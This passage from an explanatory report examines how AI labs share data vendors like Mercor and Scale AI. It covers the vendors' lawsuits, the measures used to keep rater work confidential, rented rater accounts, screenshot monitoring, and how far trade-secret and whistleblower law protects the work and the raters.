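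Mercor describes some of this sharing as an advantage. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) says that labs and other businesses draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and post-training infrastructure. "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other," Foody writes. This refers to an exchange between AI labs and companies that use AI, and Foody does not mention one between competing labs. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all Mercor clients, and it would be hard to confine general lessons about recruiting experts or writing good tasks to one of them.

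Mercor's purchase of the startup Deeptune in July 2026 could make it easier to sell the same practice environments to several labs. Deeptune had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which agents can practice. Selling several labs access to the same simulated accounting program reveals less about each lab than a custom project would, since the program exists whether or not a particular lab wants it. Records of what a lab does inside the program and where its agent fails would still be sensitive.

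Labs have some reason to accept a shared vendor, because each one benefits from experience the others paid for. Newer labs gain the most, while the lab with the best methods gains the least. Nobody has measured how much useful knowledge spreads this way, and a lab would struggle to detect it. If two models become good at banking in the same year, the cause could be a shared vendor, published research or both labs' interest in selling to banks, which have money to spend.

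A vendor that depends on a few labs also has a strong incentive to keep each lab's specific plans and files from the others. Mercor gets 91 percent of its revenue from model developers and could lose much of its business if one client caught it passing secrets to another. That incentive may weaken, since Mercor expects these developers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, though its new business customers will presumably want confidentiality too.

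### Scale's lawsuit against Mercor

Vendor staff usually know more than raters, because they deal with the client and can see the whole project. On September 3, 2025, Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management, in a federal court in California, accusing Ling of taking this kind of knowledge to Mercor.

Scale alleged that Ling had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor. The documents included strategies for dealing with customers and product information. Many concerned one large client, which the complaint calls "Customer A". Scale also said that Ling had pitched Mercor's services to that client before leaving Scale. Gizmodo's *AI Startups and the Case of the Allegedly Missing Trade Secrets* reports that Scale valued the business at "millions of dollars".

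Surya Midha, another Mercor co-founder, said that Ling had told the company about old documents in his drive, but that Mercor had never accessed them and had no interest in Scale's trade secrets. Mercor had offered to have Ling destroy the files, but Scale objected that this would destroy evidence. Ling wrote on social media that he had "never used" any of the files and had no "nefarious intent".

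Scale and Mercor both say that Ling had Scale's documents. According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), Scale also claims that Mercor's lawyer conceded that Ling was working on the large customer's account. The companies mainly dispute whether Mercor used the documents or encouraged Ling to take them. Ling could have been useful on that account without opening the files, because he already knew the customer.

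Scale sought damages, the return of its documents and an order stopping Mercor from using them. TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor* reports that Scale's claim against Ling was for breach of contract. Law360's *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025) quotes Scale's description of the documents as "a roadmap for unfairly competing with Scale". It lists no ruling or settlement, and none has become public elsewhere, so the allegations remain unproven.

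Scale alleged that Mercor learned how Scale sold its services. It did not accuse Mercor of giving Customer A's plans to a competing lab. But a good strategy for selling to a lab presumably describes what the lab needs, how much it might spend and what it dislikes about its current data. Scale treated its strategy documents as its own secrets, although some of the information in them may have been just as sensitive for the customer.

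### What employees may take with them

It is easier to bring a legal case over copied files than over what someone remembers, because download records and forensic checks can provide evidence of copying. In 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, accusing him of copying files about Grok shortly after he agreed to join OpenAI. xAI said that Li had admitted taking documents and that it had found more on his devices.

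xAI had less success against OpenAI itself. It accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in June 2026 for the second time. She found that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft.

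That case involved people moving between two labs, and Lin ruled on xAI's allegations without a trial. Her reasoning seems to apply also to someone who moves from a vendor to a lab. A lab could hire a project manager from Scale or Mercor and ask about their previous job without necessarily breaking the law. An employment contract might still require the manager to keep specific client information secret, but few contracts could stop someone from remembering which kinds of task had worked.

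Wang's move to Meta is the most prominent example. Google could stop sending work to Scale, but it could do nothing about what Wang had learned there in the years before the sale.

### Mercor's plan to serve Chinese developers

Labs already tolerate sharing Mercor with direct competitors. Two people familiar with Mercor's plans told The Information that it wanted to use a new office in Asia to win Chinese model developers as clients. Foody's November 2026 announcement mentions new offices in New York and London but not in Asia.

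A Chinese developer could benefit from a US lab's work without seeing its files. It could hire a vendor that had already found out which tasks worked and whose experts had learned to write rubrics on US projects. The developer would be paying for experience, as OpenAI and Google do. US labs could also learn indirectly from what Chinese developers ordered.

Keeping these clients' work separate could be unusually awkward. Anthropic, one of Mercor's customers, has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. If one of those companies hired Mercor, Anthropic would have to trust the vendor not to let that company see Anthropic's rubrics and prototypes.

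The US labs' response would also help explain why Google left Scale. If they stayed with Mercor, that would suggest that labs mind a competitor owning their vendor much more than a competitor using it. If they left, fear of shared knowledge would be a more likely explanation than it was for Google, because no competitor would have bought a stake in Mercor. However, political pressure to avoid a vendor with Chinese clients could also make them leave.

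## How labs and vendors divide and conceal the work

A lab that shares a vendor with its competitors can still limit what each person at the vendor sees. The table lists the main measures. Most target raters and do little to restrict the vendor itself.

| Measure | Whom it hinders | Whom it does not hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the client's name | Raters and readers of job advertisements | The vendor |
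| Blinding | Raters | Anyone who can run a classifier on the answers |
| Splitting work among vendors | Each vendor, and a thief who robs only one | A rater, who sees the same screen as before |
| Opening files only to named people | Outsiders with a link, raters on other projects | Raters on the project, or anyone using their accounts |
| Secure offices or locked-down computers | Raters who want to copy files | Raters with good memories |
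| Identity checks | Strangers and banned raters | Someone renting a verified account |
| Monitoring software | Raters who paste tasks into other programs | A rater with a phone camera |
| Confidentiality agreements | Reporters and competitors who need raters to talk | Thieves, and people who never signed |
| Using employees | Vendors and their raters | Employees who leave for a competitor |

### Hiding names and splitting the work

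The simplest way to conceal the work is to leave the client's name out of the job. Outlier, Scale AI's platform for raters with skills such as coding or physics, does not reveal its clients, though AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* cites documents that point to Google and Meta. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), an announcement by an Austrian privacy group, names Meta, OpenAI, Google and the US government as Scale customers. Even when a vendor's customers are known, a code name can hide which one is behind a particular project, but only if the documents omit the client's name, which the Apple guidelines used in Barcelona did not.

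Blinding works better against raters than against vendors, because vendors can use a classifier, which identifies models far more accurately than people do. A lab could send its own model's answers to one vendor and the competitor's to another, and ask each to score them from 1 to 7. Neither vendor could then tell which model scored higher. But the two groups of raters might use the scale differently, and the lab would lose the direct comparison. No lab is publicly known to do this.

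Splitting the comparisons at random among several vendors conceals little. If a lab divides 3,200 comparisons equally among four vendors and the competitor's model wins 60 percent of the time, each vendor can measure that rate to within 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for a single vendor handling them all. All four could still tell that the lab was losing. Dividing the work by subject hides more, since a vendor that handles only legal questions learns nothing about the model's history answers, though it still learns how weak the model is in law.

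Using more vendors also gives thieves more places to break in. If each vendor has a 5 percent chance of a breach in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one breach among four vendors is almost 19 percent. A thief who breached one vendor would get only a quarter of the work, so splitting makes large losses rarer and small ones more common.

Little public evidence shows that labs split work mainly to keep it secret. Google had spent more than a year trying to spread its orders among vendors before Meta bought into Scale, but large customers often use several vendors to get better prices. Mercor has separate teams build a simulated office and write the tasks for it, which limits what each team sees, but the two jobs also require different skills.

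### Who can open the files

Anyone with a link could open the 85 Scale documents that Business Insider reviewed in June 2025. Ticong adds that some files were editable, so an outsider could have changed the instructions raters followed. Contractors described the system as "incredibly janky".

The usual alternative to open links is to list who may open each file. The vendor can then see who has read it and remove people when they leave the project. Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had disabled public document sharing for all users. It did this before the article appeared, so the change can't have been very difficult. Scale had probably left the links open because adding thousands of short-term raters to lists is tedious.

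The restriction stops strangers who find a link, but a rater with permission to read a manual can still photograph it. Vendors can make copying harder by having raters work in a supervised office or on computers that block it. But Apple's Barcelona guidelines got out even though the raters worked in an office.

Mercor's raters seem to use their own computers, since one of the lawsuits against the company concerns screenshots of personal devices. Speed is a bigger obstacle to supplying laptops than cost, because a vendor can hardly ship one for a project like Katya's, which stopped two days after she joined. At $1,000 each, laptops for 30,000 people would cost $30 million, or 1.5 percent of Mercor's annualized revenue in June 2026, so cost is unlikely to be the main reason.

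### Rented accounts

Limiting a file to named accounts helps only if the vendor knows who is using them. To join Outlier, a rater provides a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. Outlier bases pay on customary rates in the rater's country, so someone in Kenya can earn much more through a Canadian or Italian account. This has created a black market in Outlier accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp.

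Two reporters for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that investigates automated systems, went undercover among sellers of Outlier accounts. Posing as a man in Spain, they met a seller with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an account with Spanish details. He planned to connect through a residential proxy, a service that makes a computer appear to be in a home in another country. The reporters stopped when Outlier sent a text to the Spanish phone and asked for photo identification. They also tried to buy a finished account. They paid $100, but the seller demanded $50 more and never delivered the account.

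They posed as an account owner who would pay someone else 40 percent of the earnings to do the work, and spoke to six people in Kenya. All six said they had used proxies to get past Outlier's location checks. One of them, Jonathan, said he had worked on an Italian account until its project ended. As proof, he sent images showing dates, project names and the address of his Italian proxy.

Jonathan's images are the best evidence that strangers got in. The sellers' claims, such as one man's boast of ten new accounts a day, may have been part of a fraud. The images were also a small leak, because they showed project names to someone Jonathan had just met online. The account's owner had presumably accepted Outlier's confidentiality terms, but Jonathan may never have agreed to them.

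Someone who controls many accounts can see much more than a single rater can. Another Kenyan, Mugo, said he managed a team and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If 40 raters worked on one side-by-side project at the pace of Google's Claude comparisons, they would complete 640 comparisons a day. That would be enough to measure a 60 percent win rate to within 4 points, if the raters knew which model wrote each answer. A competitor could rent accounts to do this, though it couldn't choose which client's projects they received, and there is no public evidence that one has tried.

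Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies everyone's identity before they start work and looks for suspicious behavior. It did not directly say whether the person who signs up always does the tasks. Mugo's blocked accounts suggest that these checks catch some people.

Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found purportedly verified accounts for sale too. Internal documents showed that Scale had been fighting duplicate accounts and disguised locations for years and, to reduce cheating, had barred people in some countries from projects. The bans may have increased demand for rented accounts, since someone in a barred country can't work without one. Another vendor, Mindrift, covers account transfers in its public fraud prevention guide, so the problem is not limited to Scale.

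Identity checks also don't show whether workers know their subject. Futurism describes internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale project that was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, people submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and text written by GPT models, and Scale often paid them.

### Monitoring and the copies it creates

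Vendors can watch for misuse by recording what raters do on their computers. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a notice that Scale issued to Outlier's raters in August 2026. On monitored projects, Scale can take a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes record video. It deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it can keep video for 90 days. Raters may refuse monitoring, but then can't do paid work on projects that require it. Scale says the monitoring prevents fraud, protects clients' confidentiality and keeps payments accurate.

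Capturing one image a minute would often miss a single leak but probably catch repeated ones. If a rater takes 15 seconds to paste a prompt into ChatGPT, the chance that an image captures it is about one in four. After ten such visits, the chance of at least one capture is about 94 percent. A person or program must then recognize what the image shows. According to the notice, an automated detection can lead Scale to suspend an account or withhold pay, in severe cases because of a single image. The images would not show a rater photographing the screen with a phone.

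Mercor uses software from Insightful, mainly to check the hours it pays for. Insightful's marketing page, *Minimizing Work Fraud While Hyperscaling*, says the software detects devices that keep a mouse moving and flags work patterns that don't look human. Insightful also claims the software prevents up to $9 million a week in fraud. That would be more than a third of Mercor's average weekly revenue in the first half of 2026, so the figure is best treated as advertising.

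Recording a rater's screen creates another copy of the confidential task. If 1,000 raters each work 20 hours a week on a monitored project, capturing one image a minute produces 1.2 million images a week. Many would show the prompt, both answers and the grading criteria together. A vendor that kept every image would have more than 60 million after a year, but deleting them after seven days would limit a single theft to about a week's images.

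This danger is central to some of the lawsuits that followed the Mercor breach. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* summarizes a complaint the law firm helped file in April 2026, which alleges that Mercor used Insightful to collect screenshots of workers' personal devices and that the attackers took them along with other data. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports a further allegation that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor said it strongly disputed the lawsuits' "speculative claims".

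The claim about sharing has some support from Insightful's own page, which says the software lets Mercor "and its AI lab clients" see what workers are doing but does not mention screenshots. The theft of screenshots is still an allegation, and nobody has publicly shown that any of the screenshots contained a client's task.

A lab would learn little from images of its own project, but Scale warns in its notice that an image may also include other tabs and notifications. If someone who rates for two vendors has both tasks open, an image made to protect one lab's work could show that lab a competitor's. No such case is publicly known.

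On October 27, 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, up to 19 trackers followed Outlier's raters and recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers found that the recorded file could be turned into a video of a whole work session. If the video showed the task, anyone holding the file would have a copy of the task.

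noyb also alleges that trackers linked to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook received details of the pages that raters visited. Facebook belongs to Meta, which competes with several of Scale's clients, so page details that identified a project could be sensitive. The complaints concern workers' privacy, though, and do not claim that Meta learned anything about a competitor's model. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that Scale called the claims unfounded and inaccurate. No regulator has ruled on them.

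The complaints also object to identity checks that help guard against account renting. Raters must send their documents and a video of their face to Persona, an identity-checking company, and noyb says that Outlier repeats these checks without explanation. Scale has a plausible reason to repeat them, because a check at sign-up can't show who is using the account a month later. But if the regulators decide that the checks are too invasive, renting an account may become easier.

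### How vendors caught OpenAI's raters using AI

In September 2026, Cox reported that vendors had dismissed several people working on OpenAI's models for using AI to do their ratings. One rater said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the raters Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which said it removes people as soon as it confirms that they used AI to complete a task.

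Human reviewers did at least part of the detection work. One document instructed reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's answers rather than rely on a single clue, and not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because such tools are unreliable. Mercor said it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, but Cox's account doesn't show that monitoring software caught any of the people dismissed.

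Reviewers can be wrong too. Scale's open files named contractors it had "mistakenly banned", although the bans may have had nothing to do with AI.

Raters trying to catch cheaters also posted examples in Slack channels and asked one another whether AI had written them. One said the answer was usually yes. Each post could show part of a task to colleagues who had no other reason to see it, which compartmentalization is meant to prevent.

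The ban on AI tools protects secrets as well as quality, because it keeps prototypes' answers out of other companies' chatbots. Mercor explained the ban by saying that it hires people for their expertise and judgment, and did not mention leaks.

Checks for AI use do not catch every bad rating. A rater who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about sometimes deliberately choosing the worst answer to sabotage training. One such person has little effect on a large project. If one rater in a hundred reversed every choice, a true win rate of 60 percent would be measured as 59.8 percent.

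### Moving sensitive work to employees

A lab can keep some tasks away from vendors by hiring raters itself, as xAI did with the journalist who corrected Grok. This is practical for a project as small as InstructGPT, because a lab could employ about 40 people and have them work on its own computers.

This is much harder to do when a project needs chemists for three weeks and bankers the next month. Employees can also learn more than raters do, and may be able to copy files that raters never see.

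Labs' published security policies reveal little about how labs divide this work. When Anthropic adopted stricter protections in May 2025, it said they would make it harder to steal its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Raters never receive the weights. The model runs on the lab's servers and raters see only its answers, so a lab can protect its weights well and still reveal a prototype's mistakes to raters.

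### What concealment costs in quality

Raters may do worse work if they don't know what it is for. Chandler and Kapelner tested this in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs. They hired 2,471 people in the United States and India, who did not know they were in an experiment. Workers had to click on the center of each of the 90 cells in an image, and earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the second and so on, down to 2 cents.

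The researchers told one group that it was marking tumor cells to help medical researchers. They told a second group only to mark "objects of interest" and warned a third that its work would not be kept.

| What workers heard | Labeled at least one image | Labeled five or more | Cells marked to within two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were helping medical researchers | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
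| No purpose | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% |
| The work would be discarded | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% |

People who knew the purpose were about 23 percent more likely to label five or more images than people who were told no purpose. In the main analysis, knowing the purpose had no significant effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell clearly only among people who expected their work to be thrown away. The researchers could measure accuracy only for people who chose to label something, and they caution that those who gave up might have been less careful.

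A rater who knows neither the client nor the purpose is most like the group that was not told the purpose of its work. This suggests that secrecy makes raters harder to recruit and keep but does not make them careless. The effect may be smaller for AI companies, since helping cancer researchers is an unusually appealing reason to work. One of the dismissed raters similarly told Cox that they had turned to AI because the work brought no joy and no sense of contributing to society.

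However, secrecy could do more harm in rating than in clicking on cells. A worker can find the center of a cell without knowing what the label is for, but the best answer to a question about ibuprofen depends on whether the user is a patient or a pharmacist. A rater who doesn't know which of them the product serves could work carefully and still choose the wrong answer. The lab can describe the intended user without naming itself, though this reveals a little of its strategy.

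Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment with the lawyers and doctors who now write rubrics. Their higher pay might make the purpose matter less to them, but they also need more context to do the job well. The 2012 results can't show which effect is stronger.

### Can a secret survive thousands of raters?

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information counts as a trade secret if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it is valuable because other people don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means. The law sets no limit on how many people may see the information.

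*Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries*, a 1991 case decided under state law, resembles the labs' situation. Rockwell, which made printing presses, gave drawings of its parts to outside suppliers. The suppliers signed confidentiality agreements and had to return the drawings after finishing an order, but Rockwell did not enforce this. A lower court threw out Rockwell's case against a competitor because Rockwell had been too careless. A federal appeals court revived it, reasoning that precautions cost money and that a company doesn't lose its secrets by showing them to a limited number of outsiders for a particular purpose.

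A lab could make the same argument about raters, who need to see a task to do it. Confidentiality agreements, code names and restricted files would help show that it had taken reasonable measures. But the lab would find it harder to claim "a limited number of outsiders" with ten thousand people on a project, especially if some used rented accounts. A court would probably consider both the number of raters and how well the lab and its vendor enforced their rules.

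Scale's open links would make it harder to argue that the documents had been protected. If Google's contract required Scale to keep Google's manuals confidential, Google could still say that it had acted reasonably and that Scale had been careless. Scale would have more difficulty defending its handling of its own documents. In its lawsuit against Mercor, Scale must show that it protected the files it accuses Ling of taking. Mercor could cite the links that Scale had left open until that June, though they led to different files.

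Trade-secret law lets competitors study a product that is already on sale, so it is more useful against a competitor that uses rubrics copied from an unreleased project. It does little to protect a lab from a rater who leaks information, because someone earning $15 an hour can't pay for the damage.

### Raters who report safety problems

Confidentiality agreements can also discourage raters from reporting dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at developers of the most advanced models from retaliation, but only if they are employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A rater hired by a vendor as an independent contractor does not qualify, even if the job is to find prompts that make a model produce weapon instructions. SB 1047, the broader bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would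 have covered some contractors who worked on such risks.

SB 53's whistleblower rules also focus on very large harms, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and on violations of the law itself. A rater's report that a chatbot flirted with children would usually fall outside both categories. The law lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state, but doing so doesn't protect a contractor's job.

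The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people, including contractors, from trade-secret lawsuits if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect disclosures to reporters, and it does not stop a vendor from ending a contractor's work.

California separately protects employees who report suspected violations of law to the government. A rater could seek this protection by arguing that the vendor had misclassified them as a contractor. The state generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. A company that sells raters' work would struggle to show this, although the law has exceptions. Even a rater who won would most likely be the vendor's employee, not the lab's, so SB 53 would still not apply.

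Raters in the European Union may be better protected. The EU's whistleblower directive covers self-employed people and those who work for contractors and subcontractors, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of violations of the AI Act. To be protected, raters usually have to go to the company or a public authority before speaking to the press. They must also have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report breaks the law, which can be difficult for someone who sees one task at a time and doesn't know whose model it is.
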